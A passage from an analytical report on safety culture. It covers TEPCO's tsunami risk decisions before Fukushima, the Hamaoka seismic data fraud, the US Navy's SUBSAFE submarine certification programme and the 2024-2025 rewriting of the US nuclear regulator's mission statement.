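| February 2008 | A rough estimate using a government earthquake assessment of July 2002 | 7.7 m or more |
| Spring 2008 | A detailed calculation using the same assessment | Up to 15.7 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15 m in places |

The government assessment came from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a state body of officials and scientists. In 1896 an earthquake off Sanriku, north of Fukushima, had caused a great tsunami. The headquarters concluded that a similar earthquake, of about magnitude 8.2, could occur anywhere along the offshore trench from Sanriku to Boso, near Tokyo, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. The headquarters estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that such an earthquake would occur somewhere in this zone within 30 years.

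Experts disagreed about how far to trust this assessment, and the Tokyo High Court reviewed the dispute in a 2025 judgment. Before the assessment was published, disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected that it relied on very little data and could not justify large investments. In 2003 the headquarters itself graded the reliability of its estimates of both location and probability as C, or "rather low", on a scale from A to D. But when the civil engineers' society surveyed specialists in 2004, the seismologists on average gave 60 per cent weight to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40 per cent to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima.

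In December 2004 a TEPCO affiliate, drawing partly on this survey, gave the two views equal weight and estimated that the yearly chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 was slightly less than 1 in 100,000. This looks too low. A 20 per cent chance in 30 years is about 1 in 135 a year. If the headquarters had an even chance of being right and, purely for illustration, one such earthquake in ten would flood the plant, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,700. The affiliate's method was still experimental, but TEPCO later concluded that such methods had led it to underestimate how often large tsunamis occur.

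TEPCO's staff also took comfort from the lack of any record of a giant tsunami at the site. Written records went back a few centuries and geological evidence about 1,000 years. By the rule of three, even 1,000 years with no recorded giant tsunami is consistent with a yearly risk as high as about 1 in 330.

### What TEPCO did with the 15.7-metre result

In 2006 the government told operators to recheck their plants against new guidelines, which covered even very rare tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers thought they would have to use the 2002 assessment, partly because some of the scientists behind it would be reviewing the company's work. In February 2008 a manager presented the figure of 7.7 metres at a meeting the president attended. The executives later denied hearing about it. The High Court found that the manager had presented it, but that nobody had discussed it or decided anything.

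On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the 15.7-metre result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. The figure surprised everyone who had not seen it before. It applied to the southern edge of the site, where the water would stand 5.7 metres deep around the buildings. The engineers said that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high, or a lower wall and an offshore breakwater. One of them conceded that the 2002 assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but said that it could not be ruled out scientifically. In their slides, the engineers also warned of a "risk" in showing the current results to outside experts.

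Muto asked for more information and did not commit to building anything. By early August he had told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, that TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study the assessment and would build defences if the study found they were needed. This was a defensible way to settle a scientific question, but it left the plant unprotected in the meantime. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

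### The safety myth

Japanese writers use the phrase "safety myth" for the belief that the country's reactors could not have a severe accident. The government and the utilities had encouraged this belief among the public and in the towns that agreed to host reactors. The belief made any later safety improvement hard to explain. If a utility proposed more protection, residents could ask why a safe reactor needed it, why the company had been running the reactor without it, and why the reactor should not be shut down until the work was finished. Opponents could raise the same questions in court.

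In *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization*, a task force report from October 2012, TEPCO (2012) admitted that it had taken no further measures against severe accidents after 2002, partly because it worried that they would increase public anxiety, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and help people who sued. It also described a "latent fear that plant shutdown would be required" until the measures were in place. Staff feared that publishing their tsunami studies would also lead to a shutdown. The company's risk management committee discussed tsunamis only as a threat to its licences.

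The division of work added to the problem. According to the task force, the people who estimated tsunami heights did not realise that water above ground level would lead directly to a severe accident. The people responsible for the equipment, who might have realised it, accepted the 5.7-metre figure without checking how cautious it was. This is structural secrecy of the kind Vaughan found at NASA. But the parliamentary inquiry described below found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that flooding at ground level could cut off all power, so at least some people understood the danger.

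UPI's *Tepco admits Fukushima mistakes* (2012) points out that TEPCO had maintained until then that it had done its best to prevent an accident. The company had a reason to appear contrite, since it wanted to restart another plant. But admitting mistakes was awkward while it faced lawsuits, which makes the admission more credible. The admission is still an account of motives written after the event, so the June 2008 slide about the risk of showing results to experts is better evidence, though the risk is left unspecified.

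A company that has said an accident cannot happen contradicts itself if it acknowledges even a small risk, so it has a reason not to commission a study that might find one. If it had instead published an estimate of 1 in 10,000, it could raise the figure to 1 in 5,000 and explain what it had learned.

The penalty for reporting a risk also comes sooner than the accident. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, a manager who stays in post for five years has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the disaster, but one who reports the risk may face a shutdown within months. A shutdown would have been serious for TEPCO, whose two Fukushima plants generated the equivalent of about 23 per cent of the electricity its region used in 2008. This pressure is an organisational cause because honest managers would feel it too. They could put off the penalty without lying, by asking for another study.

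### The regulator and the culture

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings and reported in July 2012. In the summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the root causes to "organizational and regulatory systems" rather than to the competence of any individual.

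The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, NAIIC described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. NISA depended on the companies for expertise, and because it had approved the reactors as safe, it too would have had to explain why they needed more protection. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, for example, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site and briefed NISA on the measures, but NISA did not pass them on. NAIIC thought the accident might have been prevented if TEPCO had received and adopted them.

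The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a different explanation in the introduction to the English edition. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to habits such as "reflexive obedience" and "groupism". He added that other Japanese people in those posts might well have done the same. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. Other critics noticed that the passage was missing from the Japanese version.

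Culture is also too broad to explain why some Japanese plants did better than others. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami about 13 metres high, but its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. According to TEPCO's June 2008 slides, Japan Atomic Power was already planning its response on the basis of the 2002 assessment, while Tohoku Electric meant to ask experts to support its view that it need not use the assessment. Onagawa therefore survived because its builders had chosen the site cautiously decades earlier, not because Tohoku Electric handled the new evidence better. Japanese culture also cannot explain why the American space agency and the Soviet nuclear ministry had discounted warnings.

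The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report placed less weight on collusion. It identified as a major factor the widespread assumption that Japan's plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The IAEA's account points more towards a sincere shared belief, whereas NAIIC's suggests that people protected an arrangement that suited them. TEPCO's documents give some support to both accounts. Its tsunami assessors believed 5.7 metres was a cautious figure, while others at the company feared how the public would react to a higher one.

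### Whether the tsunami was foreseeable

Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, according to *News Watch*, a publication of the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Three former executives then stood trial for negligence over injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 evacuated patients. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and a higher court upheld the acquittals in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) made the acquittals of two of them, Muto and Takekuro, final. The third, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

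The case depended on what the executives could have done in time. The lawyers acting as prosecutors did not prove that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall and other defences before March 2011, so the only way to prevent the accident was to shut the plant. The courts regarded a shutdown as a drastic step for a company legally obliged to supply electricity, and one that would have required evidence of a "realistic possibility" that a tsunami would rise above 10 metres. The Supreme Court accepted that the 2002 assessment did not provide such evidence, because it lacked positive support, had a low reliability grade, and had not been adopted in full by nuclear and disaster authorities. Masahide Maeda (2025), an emeritus professor, considered the result predictable under existing negligence law.

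One of the judges, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittals but wrote separately that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result promptly. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart unless they met the government's technical standards. If TEPCO had reported the figure in 2008 and the government had ordered it to protect the plant, the reactors might all have been idle when the tsunami came. Kusano admitted that the government might not have given the order. But his argument avoids the hardest question in the trial, because TEPCO could have reported the calculation without knowing that a tsunami was coming.

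In July 2022, in a lawsuit brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, then about $97 billion, for failing to act on a scientifically credible warning. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment behind the warning, but that it was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the law professor Yoichiro Hamabe defends the earlier ruling, arguing that the executives had received the warning and had sought other expert opinions to justify delay.

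The state has also avoided liability. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state did not owe compensation. The majority reasoned that a wall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. Lower courts have followed the decision. In September 2026 an Osaka court rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees but ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about ¥90 million in total, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang 2026).

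None of these rulings shows that TEPCO's estimate of the risk was reasonable. The criminal courts asked whether a tsunami was likely enough to oblige particular people to shut down a plant, whereas a safety engineer would ask whether the risk was acceptable given the consequences of an accident. A tsunami with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year might not count as a realistic possibility in a criminal trial, but over the 40-year life of a reactor it would mean about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. The low reliability grade would also matter less to the engineer, because an uncertain warning is still a reason to take cheap precautions. TEPCO's own task force concluded that the company could have acted on its earlier tsunami studies by adding further layers of protection in case water got in.

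### The new regulator and Hamaoka

In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission outside the industry ministry. Existing reactors had to meet stricter earthquake and tsunami standards before restarting. Of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors, 15 had resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The reform dealt with much of what NAIIC had criticised, but the NRA still relied on data from the companies.

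The Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, stands where scientists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, closed it in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. For the restart, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that employees had in fact first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average.

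A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, and Zhang reports that the committee could not judge the other 17 because it lacked records. The manipulation had begun by 2012. An unnamed source told the Kyodo news agency that it might have started after a 2009 earthquake shook one reactor beyond its design limits (nuclear-news, *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator*, 2026). Senior managers dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021.

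The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. However, ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top management had made an early restart a main business target and had harshly reprimanded the team handling the application for its slow progress. TEPCO had delayed acting on an unwelcome figure in 2008, whereas Chubu's staff kept any such figure from reaching the regulator. Stricter rules had given Chubu's staff a stronger motive, because a higher estimate of the shaking could mean more delay and more reinforcement.

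The NRA reviewed the application for more than a decade without exposing the deception. It suspended the review in December 2025 after following up a whistleblower's tip. Chubu then withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned in September 2026. The company expected a special loss of ¥380 billion, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). In November it asked Satoru Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay, as *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports. On 1 December Japanese media reported that the regulator had put the case in the most serious of its four categories, with a penalty expected by the end of the year.

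## The US Navy's submarine safety programme

In 1963 the US Navy lost the nuclear submarine *Thresher* with everyone on board. Within two months, while hurrying to build submarines against the Soviet Union, it created SUBSAFE, a programme under which engineers certify that a submarine will keep the sea out and can reach the surface if it floods. The programme still runs today. Its staff grew complacent in the 1980s, as NASA's did, but the Navy discovered this from its own reviews before another submarine sank.

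### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of submarines that were faster, quieter and deeper-diving than earlier ones. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing 129 people. Nobody knows exactly why. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the admiral responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, describes what the Navy thinks happened. In this account, a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

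The submarine had about 3,000 joints sealed with silver solder. During its last overhaul, the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. The sample was not random, because the yard had tested the joints that were easy to reach. But even at a tenth of that rate, about 40 of the untested joints would have been substandard.

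According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the testing stopped because going further would have required workers to strip insulation from the pipes, delaying the submarine and raising the cost. The yard's commander later said he had not thought the situation dangerous. His report on the overhaul reached his superiors in Washington only after the sinking. He had acted as if the risk were small, although his own yard's results suggested otherwise.

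Another submarine, *Barbel*, had nearly sunk in 1960 when a similar joint failed, but the Navy's court of inquiry found that "the information was not shared and acted upon". Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, did act after a joint failed on *Thresher* itself in 1961, requiring welded pipes in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater. On the rest of the submarine, workers treated the specifications as goals rather than requirements. The nuclear and non-nuclear work faced the same Cold War deadlines, so deadlines alone do not explain the lower standard.

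### How certification works

SUBSAFE covers only the watertight hull and the systems needed to recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and easier for people to accept. But a submarine can meet every SUBSAFE requirement and still catch fire or explode.

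Within the programme's scope, engineers certify the design, materials, construction and testing. They rely on "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for records that someone else can check, such as a signed weld form or a pressure test result. Without the record they cannot certify the part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, by contrast, managers treated the engineers' lack of conclusive data as a reason to fly.

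According to Leveson, SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessment because the results usually cannot be verified. NASA had also given up such calculations, and Jones blames that decision for both shuttle losses. The Navy's experience suggests that the cause was more complicated, since the Navy relied on test records while NASA relied on judgement. But the Navy's choice also means that it has no official estimate for outsiders to compare with the evidence, so they can judge its view of the risk only by how cautiously it acts.

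The Navy divides authority over each submarine among three offices.

| Office | Responsibility | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and quality | Can choose only from designs that the technical authority accepts |
| Technical authority | Technical standards and any exceptions to them | Must discuss exceptions with the other two offices |
| Safety and quality office | Audits and compliance | Does not have the final say on technical requirements |

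Any of the three Navy offices can halt a certification until the others have resolved its concern. At NASA, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy could waive a launch constraint he had imposed himself. The Navy offices are independent of one another but not of the Navy, since all three belong to the same command.

A submarine must keep its certification for its whole life. Anyone who opens up a certified system must record the work and sign for it, and crews and shipyards inspect critical parts on a fixed schedule. Audit teams of 20 to 30 people check individual submarines and the organisations that work on them. About four-fifths of each team come from other SUBSAFE sites, so the auditors also learn from what they find.

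Every year, headquarters staff from apprentices to admirals attend training about *Thresher*. They watch a video about the sinking and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### Complacency in the 1980s

In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE. Auditors found departures from the requirements, and certified components failed several times. A group of senior engineers then inspected the submarine facilities, with more urgency after *Challenger* was lost in January 1986. According to Sullivan, they concluded that past success had bred an "unacceptable level of complacency" and that people were starting to see standards as goals rather than requirements. The court of inquiry had found the same attitude in 1963.

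Until 1986, the Navy audited individual submarines but not the organisations responsible for them. It then began auditing every level, including headquarters, every two years. The safety office became a separate organisation only in September 1985, so the present three-way division of authority cannot explain why the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 22 years.

SUBSAFE's standards slipped despite its annual reminders and strict paperwork, which suggests that normalization of deviance is common even in careful organisations. Unlike NASA, the Navy looked for the problem and corrected it in time. Luck may have helped, since nobody knows how close any submarine came to sinking in those years.

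### Naval Reactors

Rickover founded the Navy's reactor organisation, Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it until 1982. He described its principles to Congress after the Three Mile Island accident, in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover* (Rickover, 1979). One person had to be responsible for the whole programme, because when several people share responsibility, nobody really has it. Designers planned for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and chose materials that engineers already understood. Rickover refused pressure to reduce the radiation shielding. Removing 100 tons would have made a typical submarine only 2 per cent lighter and exposed its crew to ten times as much radiation.

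In the foreword to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), a submarine officer who had worked with Rickover describes his methods. Rickover had his own representatives in shipyards and factories, who wrote to him every week, and he ordered finished work torn out on the mere suspicion of a fault. The letters bypassed the layers of summary in which NASA's warnings were lost. Rickover also did not depend on the Navy for his career. When its promotion board passed him over, the Senate held up the promotion list until a special board made him an admiral.

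Rickover's third successor, Bowman, said in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003) that the director now serves for eight years and has about 50 direct reports. Engineers who disagree with a proposal have their case put to the director, and Bowman said they had no fear of reprisal. Bowman was describing his own organisation, and the foreword describes a different atmosphere under Rickover, who used invective and fear to get his way. Fear normally discourages people from reporting bad news, but Rickover may have avoided this because his inspectors were likely to find the fault anyway.

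Bowman wanted every engineer at Naval Reactors to treat safety as part of the job, and kept only a small group of safety specialists as a final check. SUBSAFE relies much more on a separate safety office. Both organisations have good records, so neither arrangement seems essential.

The civilian nuclear regulator reviewed the safety of Rickover's ships, but outsiders still saw little of the programme. A congressional subcommittee later asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the programme's laboratories and test reactors, partly because of its "historically limited external oversight".

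### What the record proves

Sullivan counts 16 submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. The Navy has since lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Retired Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, a former chairman of SUBSAFE's oversight committee, notes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

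*Scorpion* was not certified. Leveson writes that the Navy shortened the submarine's overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections and improvements to get it back to sea quickly. The submarine most likely sank because one of its own torpedoes exploded on board, a hazard SUBSAFE does not cover, so the loss is weak evidence against certification. But the postponement shows that, four years after the Navy issued the requirements, its most senior officer was still willing to set them aside under Cold War pressure.

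SUBSAFE probably reduced the risk, but comparing the number of sinkings with earlier decades does not prove it. The years before 1963 include two world wars, when the Navy had to train crews and send old boats to sea in a hurry. From 1945 to 1963 it lost three submarines outside combat, about one every six years. Adding *Scorpion* makes four losses in the 69 years to 2013. If the yearly risk had never changed, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance of at least three of the four happening in the first 19 years. The Navy also started the programme because of one of those losses, which makes the earlier period look worse.

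By the rule of three, 50 years without losing a certified submarine is consistent with a risk of up to 6 per cent a year that the fleet will lose one, or one loss every 17 years. The Navy had 115 nuclear submarines in 1979 and 72 in 2003, so the upper limit for a single submarine is roughly 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 1,900 a year. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, which puts the upper limit at about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. That record is still too short to confirm the Soviet minister's figure of one meltdown in 10,000 years, which would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

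An accident in 2005 tested SUBSAFE more directly, when the submarine *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one man and wrecking the bow. The pressure hull held, the ballast system worked, and the crew surfaced and sailed home. The collision was a failure of navigation, which SUBSAFE does not cover, and such failures have continued. The War Zone's *The Story Of How The Submarine USS Connecticut Crashed* describes how *Connecticut* hit a pier in April 2021 and ran aground that October, although its crew had stopped for safety training in between.

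### Why it became a model

NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, five months before *Columbia*'s last flight, according to a progress report by NASA (2003). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board then used the Navy's two programmes to show what NASA lacked. The Navy's requirements were clear, and it seldom waived them. The board also thought SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures", unlike the shuttle programme.

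Leveson calls SUBSAFE proof that accidents in complex systems are not inevitable, a view closer to high-reliability theory than to Perrow's. She gives much of the credit to senior managers, who refuse to relax the requirements when programme managers complain that they cannot deliver on time, and who accept audits of their own work. She believes private companies could adopt most of SUBSAFE's methods, because contractors already do much of the Navy's work.

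Most of what outsiders know about SUBSAFE comes from people who ran it. Sullivan and Bowman described their own organisations to Congress, and Leveson thanks two naval officers for much of her information. Their accounts are credible partly because they include the failures of the 1980s, but no outside inquiry has examined SUBSAFE as thoroughly as the Columbia board examined NASA.

### Conditions that helped

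Submarine technology changed slowly enough for old lessons to remain useful. The manual the Navy compiled in 1974 was still the basis of the programme in 2003, and Rickover had turned down many proposals for smaller and cheaper reactors. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson writes that the most successful complex systems of the past were simple. *Thresher*, by contrast, had sunk at a time of rapid change, and its investigators concluded that the Navy's risk management had fallen behind what its submarines could do.

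The Navy also buys, owns and operates the submarines it certifies. If it accepts an unsafe one, its own people may die, as may the senior managers and designers who often join sea trials. As Bowman stressed, the Navy employs enough experts to challenge its contractors, whereas people downwind of the nuclear tests had no such influence.

The Navy could admit a safety problem and still keep its submarines in service. After *Thresher* sank, it limited how deep they could dive and lifted the limit for each one as it passed certification. TEPCO had a much stronger reason to wait, because it feared that admitting a problem would lead to a shutdown.

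Money was available too. Bowman said that when Naval Reactors needed more time or funds, it asked for them. Rickover said he had had the full support of Congress for over thirty years, though not of the Navy. But SUBSAFE was less secure than the Columbia board implied. Two months after the board praised it, Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts might soon leave the Navy unable to supervise submarine construction and maintenance properly.

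### The falsified steel tests

SUBSAFE relies on records, which people can forge. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings for submarine hulls, and the Navy required tests to show that the steel would survive a collision. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified results for 32 years. The fraud covered more than 240 batches, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. It must have begun around 1985, as the Navy was tightening its audits.

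The Navy could not have accounted for this danger, because it believed the steel had passed its tests. Its auditors could check that a record existed and that someone had signed it, but only an independent test of the metal would have exposed a false result. No submarine sank because of the steel, so decades of safe operation did not reveal the problem either.

In 2017 an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed that someone had altered the test cards. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) describes a settlement in which the company admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation. The suspect castings had gone into 30 submarines. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000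 hours of engineering work assessing the danger, and was still monitoring some of the parts.

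## How the US nuclear regulator's mission was written and rewritten

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up an agency that had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Navy's submarine safety programme has had the same purpose since 1963, so we can't tell from its record whether stating that purpose made any difference. The civilian regulator's purpose has changed twice, but much else changed at the same time.

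### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, the NRC's historian Walker (2000) writes that Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to ensure safety "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Congress asked the NRC to strike a similar balance in 2024. The AEC had a legal duty to help the industry from the start, whereas industry captured Japan's regulator over time.

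The conflict between the two jobs became public over emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. In tests on a small model in Idaho, most of the emergency water never reached the core. In 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that would have forced utilities to run some plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, called the rules inadequate, and some critics wanted to shut down the eleven plants then operating. The AEC's own licensing board said it lacked the information to approve new licences.

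At public hearings in August 1972, Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists testified that many researchers at the AEC's laboratories held a view "quite divergent" from the official one (testimony reprinted in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*). Ford opposed the AEC, but scientists at the laboratories did share some of his group's reservations, though not its alarm. Critics also complained that the AEC's reactor development division, which controlled much of the money for safety research, favoured work on a future type of reactor over tests of the ones utilities were already buying. The double mandate gave even honest officials a reason to treat doubts about cooling as an obstacle to promoting nuclear power, although an agency without that duty might have made the same choices.

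The AEC separated regulation from promotion internally in 1961 and moved its regulators to a different site in 1963. In 1973 it asked Congress for a legal separation. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The promotional work went to a new agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The split was motivated partly by safety and partly by the oil crisis, which had created support for a single energy research agency.

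The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC despite its new mandate.

### The old wording and the new

On 9 July 2024, President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which had passed with large majorities from both parties. Section 501 gave the NRC a year to update its mission statement to say that its regulation would be "efficient" and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The new statement also had to remain consistent with the laws of 1954 and 1974.

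The NRC's lawyers concluded that Congress had not changed the agency's duties. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, noted that an early draft of the bill would have given the NRC a legal mission to "improve the general welfare", but Congress dropped the phrase. Senator Tom Carper, one of the sponsors, said that section 501 did not ask the NRC to do anything it was not already doing. The lawyers offered four versions of the mission statement, and each kept the old safety standard word for word. They warned that putting "efficiently" near the start might suggest that efficiency came before safety.

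The commissioners chose wording that two of them, David Wright and Bradley Crowell, had proposed, rather than any of the four. The NRC (2025) announced the new wording on 24 January 2025.

| | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC does | "licenses and regulates" civilian use of radioactive materials | Protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology |
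| Safety | "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" | "protects public health and safety" |
| Manner of working | Not mentioned | "efficient and reliable" |
| Wider aims | Security and protection of the environment | Security and "the benefit of society and the environment" |

Congress had asked the NRC to avoid unnecessary limits, but the commissioners went further and described the agency's work as enabling nuclear power. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the commission until that month, had wanted to stay closer to the law. Hanson (2025), in *Chair Hanson’s Views on SECY-24-0083*, argued that the words "not unnecessarily limit" recognised that some limits are necessary. He also pointed out that the NRC had no authority to weigh social benefits when deciding whether a reactor was safe. In the NRC's voting papers, another commissioner replied, in effect, that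 the agency "should not lose sight of the strategic importance of nuclear energy". "Adequate protection" remained the legal test for a licence, so the new statement did not entitle anyone to build a less safe reactor.

### The arguments for and against

Developers mainly complain about cost and delay. The NRC charges them by the hour to review their applications. James Walker, head of the reactor company NANO Nuclear Energy, told Utility Dive that licensing could cost more than the physical reactor. Walker would benefit from cheaper licensing, but his claim is plausible for a very small reactor, because much of the cost of a review does not depend on the reactor's size.

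In his executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump contrasted the 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 and companies went on to complete with the only two authorised by the NRC since then that have entered commercial operation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the NRC also approved reactors that companies never finished. Faster licensing would not have saved the two half-built reactors in South Carolina, for example, which their owners abandoned in 2017 after costs soared.

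A better argument for the change is that refusing or delaying a reactor can also kill people, if a utility burns coal or gas instead. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, argued in *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* for a mission that takes such benefits into account. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor would replace a coal plant whose pollution kills 20 people a year. Two extra years of review would then lead to 40 deaths. The delay would be justified only if it prevented at least as many expected deaths, for example by taking one percentage point off the chance of an accident that would kill 4,000 people. A regulator that counts only reactor accidents could therefore make the public less safe.

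This sum depends on what the reactor would replace, since gas pollutes less than coal and wind hardly at all. It also depends on an estimate of the accident risk, and organisations that want to build something have often supplied estimates that were far too low. Even a reliable sum would face a legal objection, because Ezell and colleagues concluded that Congress had not authorised the NRC to base licensing decisions on it.

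Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the new wording would give the industry "even more ammunition" against safety requirements. A reviewer who asks for another test might now have to show that it is necessary, a reversal of the burden of proof like the one before *Challenger*'s last launch. The law still requires an applicant to show that a reactor is safe, so whether the burden shifts in practice will depend on how managers treat such reviewers.

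### The executive order, new leaders and lost staff

In the May 2025 order, Trump quoted section 501 under the heading "Reforming the NRC's Culture". He wrote that the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The NRC's lawyers had concluded seven months earlier that Congress intended the agency to remain "non-promotional". Trump also told the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, although Hanson had argued that the agency could not weigh such benefits in safety decisions.

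The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an old one could keep running. Caps on the agency's fees would enforce the deadlines. Trump told the NRC to cut staff, though it could expand some teams, and to reduce its outside committee of safety experts to the legal minimum. The agency also had to revise all of its regulations and reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires operators to keep doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. It is based on the assumption that even small doses do some harm, in proportion to their size. Trump said this assumption lacked a sound scientific basis. Radiation protection bodies have generally kept it as a precaution, because the effects of very low doses are too small to measure reliably.

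The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) calculated that the NRC had to propose its new rules by 23 February 2026. The agency missed that deadline for some of the most important rules. It published its proposal to remove ALARA in July, and in September Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight.

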